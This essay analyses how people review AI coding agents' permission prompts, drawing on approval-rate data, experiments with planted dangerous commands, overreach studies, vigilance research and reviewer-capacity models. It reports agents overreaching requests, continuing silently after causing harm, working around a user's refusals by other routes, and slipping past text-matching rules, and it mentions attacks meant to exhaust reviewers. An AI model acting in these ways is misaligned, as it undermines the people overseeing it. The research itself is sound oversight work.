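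Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported in 2019 that users accepted only about 1% of websites' requests to send notifications. Since 2020, Firefox has shown only a small icon in the address bar when a site asks before the user has clicked on anything. Google introduced a similar, less intrusive prompt in Chrome for people who usually refuse notifications and for sites whose requests few people accept.

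In 2022, Google added a model to Chrome that predicts whether the user would grant a notification request. If the user probably wouldn't, Chrome shows a quieter version of the request. If the prediction is wrong, the user may miss some notifications but can still turn them on. A model that predicts approvals and acts on them is much riskier, because a wrong prediction could let a harmful action through.

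### Europe's attempt to reduce cookie banners

Cookie banners are harder to get rid of, because European law requires consent for many cookies, and websites that sell targeted advertising want people to accept. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Euronews (2026) describes a system in which people would accept or refuse with one click, and a website would have to wait six months before asking again. People could also set their preference once in the browser, which would pass it on to websites.

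MLex's *Privacy, consumer groups call for end to cookie banners* (2026) reports that 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics urged lawmakers to keep the browser setting. The media company Bertelsmann objected in its position paper, *Digital Omnibus*, that the proposals would threaten the funding of online media and give more power to digital gatekeepers. Bertelsmann has an interest in high consent rates, but its concern about gatekeepers has some basis, since a few companies make most of the browsers people use.

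On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council removed the browser setting. Instead, the Council wants to let websites use more kinds of cookies without consent, including some that measure audiences or keep devices secure. People could still refuse with one click, but Kosmo reports that websites could ask again after only four months.

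None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article by the German news site netzpolitik.org, says that the European Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament on data protection and online privacy, so the browser setting could return.

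The choice greatly affects how often people would have to answer. Someone who regularly visits 50 websites and refuses tracking on all of them could get about 150 requests a year under the Council's rule, because each site could ask her about three times. The Commission's six-month rule would reduce that to 100, and a browser setting that every site respected would reduce it to a single decision. The Council's exemptions would remove some banners, but only by letting websites proceed without her permission. Anyone who reduces prompts from an AI agent has the same choice between recording a person's answer and no longer asking for one.

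### What carries over to sign-offs

The most encouraging results come from warnings that were nearly always right. Permission prompts from coding agents are more like cookie banners and the old Android permissions list, because they appear constantly and are usually for something harmless. Firefox users turned back from about 93% of malware warnings, whereas Anthropic's testers rejected fewer than 14% of dangerous commands. The people, tasks and dangers were very different, so how often the prompts were right may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a team will probably gain more by filtering out harmless requests than by making every prompt look like a malware warning.

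Saying no to an agent is also more disruptive than heeding a browser warning. Someone who turns back from a dangerous website can often find what she needs on another one, but a developer who rejects a command may delay her own work.

Herley's defence of ignoring warnings suits browser users, who mostly risk their own passwords and computers. It is far less suited to weapon operators, or to developers who may be risking their employer's systems and its customers' data. Organisations have to give these operators and developers time to read what they are approving, and make clear that they are expected to use it.

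The amount a reviewer knows varies just as much. Browser users often already knew the site, so they were sometimes right to continue past a warning. A developer knows her project but may not know why the agent proposed running a particular script. The weapon operator may know only what the screen shows about the vehicle. The Android results suggest that making these people look longer won't help much if they can't tell what they are approving.

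Finally, warnings and banners on the web interrupt people who are trying to do something else, and approving them is nobody's job. Approving actions is part of the weapon operator's job, so her employer can train her, limit her workload and check her decisions. The developer is in between. Her employer may expect her to check every command, but if it judges her only on how much code she finishes, she has good reason to approve each prompt without reading it, as she would a cookie banner.

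## Judging the permission prompts of AI agents

A coding agent can stop for permission dozens of times during one task, such as reorganising a website's login code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve individual actions. Two experiments published in August 2026 tested how often people reject actions they probably shouldn't allow. Participants rejected about one in seven in one experiment and about six in ten in the other.

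### From proposed action to answer

The language model in a coding agent can only request actions, such as running a command or editing a file. Each structured request is called a *tool call*, and a surrounding program called the *harness* carries it out. The harness can therefore hold a call until the user approves it. After running the call, the harness returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. This can happen hundreds of times in a session.

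Anthropic documents the order in which its coding agent, Claude Code, checks each call:

1. Hooks, which are small programs that users can add, may block the call.
2. Deny rules block any call they match.
3. Ask rules send any call they match to a person.
4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, may approve the call. In the ordinary manual mode it leaves the decision to the remaining steps.
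5. Allow rules approve any call they match. Claude Code also approves some calls here without a rule, such as reading a file in the project folder.
6. A person decides about whatever is left.

Claude Code checks ask rules before allow rules, so someone who has allowed every `git` command will still get a prompt for `git clean` if an ask rule covers it. It normally runs a set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, without asking.

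The example prompt in Anthropic's user documentation is a request to run a project's tests. It shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a notice that the command requires approval, followed by four possible answers.

| Answer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs once. |
| Yes, and don't ask again | The command runs, and Claude Code saves a rule that allows similar commands in future sessions on the same project. When the request is to change a file, the wider approval lasts only until the session ends. |
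| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs, and an automatic reviewer checks later actions in the user's place. |
| No | The command doesn't run. |

Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt has room to show everything the new rule would allow. But the rule matches the wording of a command, and `npm test` runs whatever the project currently defines as its tests. If the agent later edits those tests, the rule will allow the new version too.

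Other products ask for approval of different actions. OpenAI's Codex can work inside a sandbox without asking and request approval only when it needs to go outside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compared six coding agents and found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked before changing a project file with their built-in tools, while Codex, Cursor and OpenCode didn't. A developer who approves every prompt in Codex may therefore have approved far fewer actions than one who does the same in Claude Code, so comparing their approval rates makes little sense.

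Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions for the browser. They conclude that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users can't see into or control much.

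### What the prompt leaves out

Like `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command can run harmful code that the prompt doesn't show, and that code may come from outside the developer's own project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `cargo build`, the standard command for building a program written in Rust. If one of the outside packages the program uses is malicious, the build can read the developer's private login key and change her command-line settings.

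Sometimes the prompt contains all the information the user needs, but in a form that few people would want to read. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project, Codex requested approval for a shell script that began by checking whether the file existed. The user would have had to read the whole script to confirm that it would make only the requested change.

The short description above a command is easier to read than the command itself, but the agent writes it. Anthropic removes these descriptions before its automatic reviewer judges an action, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A person at a permission prompt still sees the description, and if she reads only "Run the test suite", she is relying on the agent's account of what it is about to do.

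A developer also can't count on the agent to tell her afterwards about a bad approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports of actual or demonstrated harm where the agent's reaction was clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People probably don't report typical sessions, so this isn't the rate for all mistakes.

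Users also can't always tell what a refusal will do. If a Claude Code user rejects an action without a comment, the agent normally stops and waits. If she adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and keeps working, often by trying something else. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex, after which it stopped asking but continued with the task. He couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set.

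Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to indicate whether they are rejecting one action or ruling out a whole approach. "Don't read my passwords file" is narrower than "don't do anything that needs my password". Users can express the wider ban in a comment, but only as an instruction to the model, which may not follow it.

### Approval rates of 93% and 97%

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The rejection rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%, which could be a sign of growing fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted either figure, and the users and prompts may have changed. For instance, it introduced its automatic reviewer between the two reports, and people who switched to it no longer answered most prompts themselves. If they had rejected more prompts than other users, their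 switch would have raised the approval rate.

Many users may well click reflexively, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but that rate alone is poor evidence for it. In a test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the automatic reviewer blocked only 0.4%, letting through an even larger share than people do, because nearly all the calls were harmless. Some of the rejections by people probably have nothing to do with danger, since a developer may reject a safe command because it's a waste of time.

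Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which is some evidence that they don't approve everything they see. Researchers can only find out whether users would notice a dangerous command by showing them one.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

In the test where people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic compared the answers with its automatic reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

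The automatic reviewer caught 89% of the commands. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected six that the reviewer had allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check whatever the automatic reviewer allowed would have raised the number of commands caught in this test from 937 to 943. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, or about 5%. People might look more carefully if they saw only a few prompts, but the study didn't test that.

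With this many testers, the margin of error on the human catch rate is about two percentage points either way, so chance can't explain why the rate is so low. The fall in the human catch rate from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts is much harder to interpret. The automatic reviewer's catch rate stayed flat.

If every tester had stayed as careful as those who saw the command early, they would have caught about 179 of the 1,053 commands instead of 143. By this estimate, the decline in care explains only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. The true share could be larger if care had already dropped during the first few prompts, which would fit how quickly habituation usually starts.

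The figures don't show why even fresh testers missed so many. It would have helped to ask each tester afterwards what the command would have done. If most couldn't say even on a second look, the problem would be that they didn't understand the command. If most recognised the danger at once, they probably hadn't read the prompt the first time, and clearer wording alone might not help much.

Differences between testers could also explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned session lengths at random, so the people who saw more than 50 prompts may have differed from the others to begin with. Suppose 60% of testers were careful and caught a quarter of dangerous commands, while the other 40% were hasty and caught 5%. Together they would catch 17%. If only the hasty testers worked fast enough to get past 50 prompts, the catch rate beyond that point would be 5%, even though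 nobody had become less careful. Long tasks might also have produced commands that were harder to judge.

Anthropic could have ruled out most of this by choosing at random when the dangerous prompt would appear and making sure every tester reached it. Its article doesn't mention doing so or give the number of testers at each session length. The decline is plausible given the earlier research on warnings, but this study is weak evidence of how steep it is.

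Ordinary developers could have a higher or lower overall catch rate than the testers did. The testers had none of their own projects at stake, which probably made them less careful, but they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which could have raised the rate. Developers at work also have to catch less obvious mistakes, such as a reasonable-looking command that deletes the wrong branch.

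Anthropic was arguing for automatic review, so the gaps in its article matter more. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they suited the automatic reviewer. It also omits how often testers rejected harmless prompts. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether testers noticed the danger, because someone who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same catch rate.

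The calculation used for cookie consent shows that an approval was weak evidence that an action was harmless. If people approve 97% of harmless actions, the rate at which real users approve prompts overall, and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that an action is harmless by only 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different groups of people.

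### An assistant that does too much

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry on more familiar tasks. Each of the 113 participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the user's request, such as booking a ride. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the request, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget.

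Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Some participants approved or rejected each action themselves. For others, a model let eight necessary actions through and left ten decisions to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The rest set standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

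| Arrangement | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 96 of 238 |
| Partial model review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 142 of 308 |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 133 of 199 |

Partial model review tests whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. Participants in this group had eight fewer prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with eight seconds in the group asked to approve everything. They had also learned that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. Yet they blocked slightly less overreach. The difference is too small to show that the model made people less careful, but there is no sign that removing eight easy decisions made them more careful about the rest. Cutting hundreds of prompts to ten might have a different effect.

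The people who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me first" instead of allowing or blocking the action. As a result, 199 of the 245 cases of overreach in this group led to prompts, and they approved 133 of those. Their rules automatically allowed only 15 cases and blocked 31.

It's less clear why this group approved so much more overreach when prompted. This is partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the corresponding prompts, so those who did see them were more permissive. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, since the 39.6% includes everything "never" rules stopped. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't confirm this, and participants reported similar levels of control under all three arrangements.

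Yan assigned participants at random at first, but later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Without them, that group had 16 members but still blocked about 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. The comparison with partial model review is weaker, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

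Participants' earlier preferences predicted their answers poorly. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them about examples of the same kinds of action. People with "ask me first" rules later received 56 prompts for kinds of overreach they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, because Yan's seven cases of overreach weren't all harmful. A person might welcome a $12 insurance policy even though she hadn't asked for it.

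Nearly everyone seems to have felt this way about a call to the airport to confirm the flight. In the group asked about every action, 88% let the assistant make the call, while 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Without the airport call, that group's blocking rate would have been about 68% instead of 59.6%. So 59.6% isn't strictly a catch rate for harmful actions, and it may understate how well people blocked actions they didn't want.

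### Why the catch rates differ

Yan's participants caught overreach more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. Session length can't explain most of the gap. Yan's study was shorter, at about 11 minutes and no more than 18 prompts per person, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

The wording is a more likely explanation. A person shown "Read your private messages" can see what will happen to her, but she has to work that out from a shell command, and a tester who doesn't know the command may not be able to. Yan also hid the technical names of the assistant's tools unless participants asked for more information.

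Yan's participants also had far more reason to expect trouble. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so a participant who approved everything at first would soon see another action she hadn't requested. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among an unknown number of ordinary prompts. Yan's preliminary questions may also have put people on guard. Some were about whether an assistant should read private messages or make an optional purchase without being asked, and similar actions came up later in the simulation.

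The two groups also had different jobs. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, as if they were supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to do, and the prompts interrupted it. Rejecting an action in Yan's simulation had almost no consequences, because the scripted day continued regardless.

Any of these differences could have raised the catch rate in Yan's experiment, and neither study's data can separate their effects. Another difference should have lowered it, since a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to reject than travel insurance. A developer's permission prompts are more like those in Anthropic's test, because they usually contain technical commands, are seldom harmful and interrupt other work. So 60% is an optimistic guess for a coding team's catch rate, though 13.6% may not be right either.

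Yan's results also show how little we can infer from an approval rate about how much overreach people catch. The people who decided on every action rejected about 60% of overreach and about 6% of necessary actions, and approved 73% of actions overall. If they had rejected the same shares when only one action in a hundred was overreach, they would have approved about 94%, close to Claude Code's 93%. They probably would have been less careful, though, with overreach so rare.

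### How careful developers think they are

Neither experiment observed developers doing their own work, but Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners about their habits. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. People could choose more than one answer.

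A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the agent kept "asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring." This could be habituation, or he may have reasonably concluded that the requests were harmless. Others described time pressure. One often approved requests without much thought when he was in a hurry, and another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

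These answers may be too favourable. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, although fewer than half had said they read the requests carefully. People may be unaware of how little they read, or reluctant to admit it. The researchers recruited respondents through professional contacts and online communities, so the sample may also contain a higher share of people with strong opinions about agents than a typical workplace does.

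Many of the respondents who don't read everything still try to decide which requests deserve attention. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same about unexpected requests. Others check only part of the prompt, such as the file name. This is a sensible way to save effort if the dangerous requests stand out. But a person who barely glances at a prompt may not notice that it's one she meant to read, and a malicious `cargo build` wouldn't look risky at all. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that sorting requests at a glance can fail even in easy cases.

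About 62% of the survey respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never let it act with full administrator rights. Yan's participants had also said "never" to some kinds of action, then approved many of them when a prompt appeared. Someone with a limit like this should set it as a deny rule in advance, so that it doesn't depend on her reading the right prompt carefully. If the limit matters, she also needs a sandbox, because Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of a command, and an agent can often write the same action another way.

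## Working out how many requests a person can review

Deny rules and sandboxes settle some actions before anyone sees them, but a person has to review the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two hypothetical safety checks for the same coding agent, one that sends a person five actions a day and one that sends 500. If each request takes 30 seconds to check, the first needs two and a half minutes a day and the second needs more than four hours. Few developers have four hours to spare, so a reviewer would probably answer most of the 500 requests without reading them.

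### Estimating the load

Suppose a reviewer's agents propose *a* actions an hour for *h* hours a day. A share *s* of these actions goes to her, and a real check takes *t* seconds. Then

hours of review needed per day = *a* × *h* × *s* × *t* / 3,600.

If that is more than the hours of attention she has, she will have to hurry, fall behind or stop reading.

For example, agents that propose 200 actions an hour for six hours produce 1,200 actions a day. If a quarter of them need approval and a check takes 40 seconds, the reviewer needs three hours and 20 minutes. If she can spare only one hour, she can check 90 requests properly, or 7.5% of all the actions. Answering all 300 in that hour would leave her 12 seconds for each. People in Yan's partial-review group spent about that long on actions described in plain words, and still approved 46% of the overreach they saw.

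A team can count actions and prompts from its logs, but logs from people who have turned prompts off will show fewer requests than the agent would otherwise make. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* cites hundreds of prompts per session as the reason some users let their agents do everything without asking. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the paper's 290 reports of file misuse.

The share of actions sent to a person for review depends on how cautious the rules are. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one 45. Asking a person about the rest would mean 38 requests under the pragmatic labels and 80 under the cautious ones. These reviewers were simulated, but real teams could easily disagree as much about what needs a check.

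To find out how long a real check takes, a team can give a rested reviewer a sample of real requests and time how long she needs to explain what each action would do. This is better than using times from the log, which includes everyone who clicked without reading. The mean is more useful here than the median, since a few long scripts can take up much of the total time.

The hours of attention a reviewer has are the easiest figure to exaggerate. A developer who answers prompts while doing her own work doesn't have eight hours for them. A weapon operator may have a whole shift but only seconds for each target.

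A reviewer who serves several agents also needs some slack, because their requests may arrive together. In the simplest model from queueing theory, with random arrivals and checks of varying length, a request waits about as long as an average check takes if the reviewer is busy half the time, and nine times as long if she is busy 90% of the time. So even when the total work fits in her day, requests can queue up and give her a reason to rush.

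### Why people miss rare harm

Reviewers can miss a harmful action even when they have enough time to look, especially if such actions are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one. The miss rate rose to 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool and to 30% when one in a hundred did, an increase known as the *low-prevalence effect*. At the lowest rate, each person looked at 2,000 pictures, about 20 of which contained a tool.

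People still found 70% of the tools at a base rate of 1%, so rarity alone is unlikely to explain why Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands. But people may miss a larger share of targets that are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those whose kind appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer could similarly get good at spotting familiar kinds of dangerous command but keep missing unusual ones.

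Experts doing their real jobs also show the effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers during this work than in a set where cancer was common.

One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became about 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to say they had seen one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which can mean that journals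 published mainly the striking results. Few of the experiments used base rates below 1%, which many sign-offs probably have.

The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A developer gets similar feedback each time she approves a command and it runs without trouble. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which a short run of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report the rare targets that followed. Reviewers could try starting work with a few practice requests, though it's unknown whether this would work for shell commands.

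Another explanation is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, people said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses at the lower rate. This result relies on people reporting their own thoughts, and it is hard to reconcile with the other explanation, that people mainly change how much evidence they require. Under either explanation, removing harmless requests should help, because it makes the harmful ones less rare and the work less monotonous.

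These experiments resemble the weapon operator's task more than the developer's. The operator searches a picture for signs that something is wrong, while the developer has to understand what a command will do.

### Attention over a long watch

In 1943, Norman Mackworth was commissioned to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known experiment, people watched a clock hand and responded when it occasionally jumped further than usual. They detected fewer jumps after the first half hour. This decline in detection as a watch goes on is called the *vigilance decrement*.

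*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research on how people miss more signals the longer they watch for them. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also helped considerably. Researchers still disagree about whether people become worse at recognising signals, become more reluctant to report them, or stop looking for a while.

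In these experiments, a signal disappears if the observer isn't looking, whereas an approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it. The vigilance decrement is therefore a more direct warning about veto arrangements, where an action goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* also notes that many of the laboratory tasks are dull and undemanding, and typically last 30 to 60 minutes, so it's unclear how well the results apply to office work. Still, it would be unwise to count four unbroken hours of review as four hours of full attention. A team could plan shorter sessions with breaks and compare the catch rates.

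### Repeated reminders in medicine

Doctors and nurses get computer alerts all day, and hospitals have recorded their responses for years. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Their software reminded them about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due, and warned them about dangerous drug combinations and allergies. A typical clinician received about 3.2 reminders and 0.7 drug alerts per visit. At 15 seconds each, reading them would have taken almost a minute of every appointment.

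Clinicians accepted about a fifth of reminders and fewer than 1% of drug alerts. Accepting a reminder meant acting on it, so accepting one is more like rejecting a dangerous command than approving it.

Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians and found that acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. So if a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, their model predicts that an otherwise similar clinician who gets four will accept 14%.

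Clinicians' total workload, measured by patients or by visits per year, made no clear difference to how often they accepted reminders. If the same is true of sign-offs, 20 prompts in one short task could be worse than 20 spread over a day.

Clinicians also did not gradually stop responding to new reminders. The clinics introduced six during the study, and the response rate peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then. This is evidence against the simple idea that clinicians become less likely to respond each time they see a reminder. But they already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have lost interest in alerts generally before these six arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35%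 over 36 weeks.

The number of reminders may not have caused the difference, because nobody assigned clinicians to get more or fewer of them. Clinicians who get many may have more complicated patients and less time, although the researchers adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had. A lower acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean worse care, because many alerts are irrelevant. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes similar results from UK hospitals, where nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses with fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports.

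Removing irrelevant alerts can also lower the override rate without making people more careful. In one hospital that Ancker and colleagues mention, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before a clean-up and 86% afterwards. Suppose the hospital had removed 50 of every 100 alerts, all of them ones that pharmacists used to override. Pharmacists would then override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%, without reading any alert more carefully. A team that cuts its prompts should therefore check whether its catch rate has risen, because its approval rate could fall just from removing prompts that people always approved.

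### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan's paper turns the idea of limited attention into a formula. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*l*) = max(*r_min*, 1 − slope × max(0, *l* − *C*)),

where *l* is the number of reviews she has done so far and *C* is her capacity. She catches everything until she has done *C* reviews. After that her reliability falls by a fixed amount with each review until it reaches a minimum, *r_min*. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she is still perfect after 25 reviews, catches 60% after 45 and only 20% after 65.

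Suppose a day has 100 actions, and a few harmful ones are spread evenly through it. If this reviewer has to answer all 100, she catches about 56% of the harmful ones on average. If a filter sends her only 25 actions but includes 80% of the harmful ones, she catches every harmful action she sees, so the overall catch rate is 80%. The other 20% of harmful actions run unchecked, but that is less than the 44% she would miss through tiredness if she reviewed everything.

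The filter has to be better than chance for this to work. If it picked the 25 actions at random, it would include only about 25% of the harmful ones. Asking about everything would then be safer, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, and an action nobody reviews is never caught.

Turan simulated the same trade-off with the 125 labelled actions. A program scored each action for risk, and the reviewer saw those above a chosen score. The table shows what share of actions it was safest to ask about, and how much danger still got through.

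| Capacity | Safest share to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve. It shows that asking about fewer actions can be safer if people tire in roughly this way, but it can't show that they do. The percentages would also be a poor guide for a real team, because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and labelled two-thirds of them as dangerous, whereas most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless.

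The shape of the curve is doubtful too. Habituation usually begins with a fast decline and then slows, while Turan's reviewer stays perfect for a while before declining and never recovers, even after a break. Turan also points out that no real reviewer starts at 100%, and concludes that the real share of dangerous requests let through would be higher.

Someone can also overload reviewers deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

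### What a filter could gain

The catch rates from Anthropic's test, about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts, give a less flattering picture than Turan's curve. Suppose a team asks about everything, and its reviewer is tired enough to catch 5% of harmful actions. Then the team adds a filter, which could be an automatic reviewer, that forwards 90% of harmful actions and few others. If the reviewer now stays fresh, the overall catch rate is

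0.9 × 17% = 15.3%.

If 1,000 actions a day need review and 10 of them are harmful, the tired reviewer would catch about one harmful action every two days. If the filter forwards nine of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones, she would answer about 29 requests a day instead of 1,000 and catch roughly three harmful actions every two days.

The filter doesn't have to be very good to break even. Suppose it forwards a share *q* of the harmful actions and removes enough harmless requests to keep the reviewer fresh. It then helps as long as *q* × 17% is more than 5%, so *q* must be above about 29%.

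But this comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because it treats a reviewer who is asked about everything as tired from the first prompt. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of harmful actions overall. To match that average, the filter would have to forward 80% of harmful actions, and forwarding 90% would raise the catch rate by less than two percentage points. The right comparison for a real team depends on how much of the day its reviewer spends past the first 50 prompts.

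The calculation also assumes that the number of requests causes the decline. Anthropic's testers who had long sessions may have been less careful to begin with. Salerno and colleagues suggest that pressure to deliver work can also lead to repeated approvals, and a filter wouldn't remove that pressure. If fewer requests made no difference, the reviewer would still catch only 5% of what she saw, and the filter would lower the overall catch rate from 5% to 4.5%. Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18, though both numbers are small.

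On the other hand, 17% could be too low for a filtered stream. In the example, nine of the 29 requests are harmful, so the reviewer has far more reason to expect harmful requests than Anthropic's testers did. Research on rare targets suggests she would catch more of them, unless she starts to assume that the filter has already removed them.

If a team is unsure, the filter is worth trying and the catch rate worth measuring again, because the possible gain is about ten percentage points and the possible loss is half a point. But both results are poor, since even with the filter and a fresh reviewer, about 85% of the harmful actions would still go ahead.

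## Writing a request that gets read

A reviewer who gets fewer requests still has to notice the harmful ones and understand them. Designers can help by changing how much each request covers, what it shows and how easily someone can approve it without looking. Most of these changes make approval slower, and researchers have tested only a few of them on people who had already answered many requests.

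### One command, a group of actions or a plan

Claude Code users can approve a plan before work starts, as well as single actions along the way. They reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. In August 2026, Anthropic took this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

Some of the gap could arise simply because a plan covers many actions and a user may reject it over any one of them. If she has a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, her chance of objecting to at least one of *n* steps is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which reaches 39% at about 16 steps. Users could therefore reject this many plans without looking at any step more carefully than they look at a single command.

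A developer may also reject a plan because she prefers a different library or wants the agent to write the tests first. Asking for a new plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans, so many of the 39% may have been requests for a revision.

Still, someone who asks for a different library has read at least part of the plan, whereas she can approve a command without reading anything. That favours plans, but she might still miss a dangerous step. Anthropic could test this by planting one in a plan, as it did with single commands. The 39% figure also doesn't show how long the scrutiny lasts, because Anthropic doesn't separate new users of plans from experienced ones.

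The riskiest actions in a plan need their own approval, even after someone has approved the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But an agent may depart from its plan when a step fails, and the plan may not show the exact commands.

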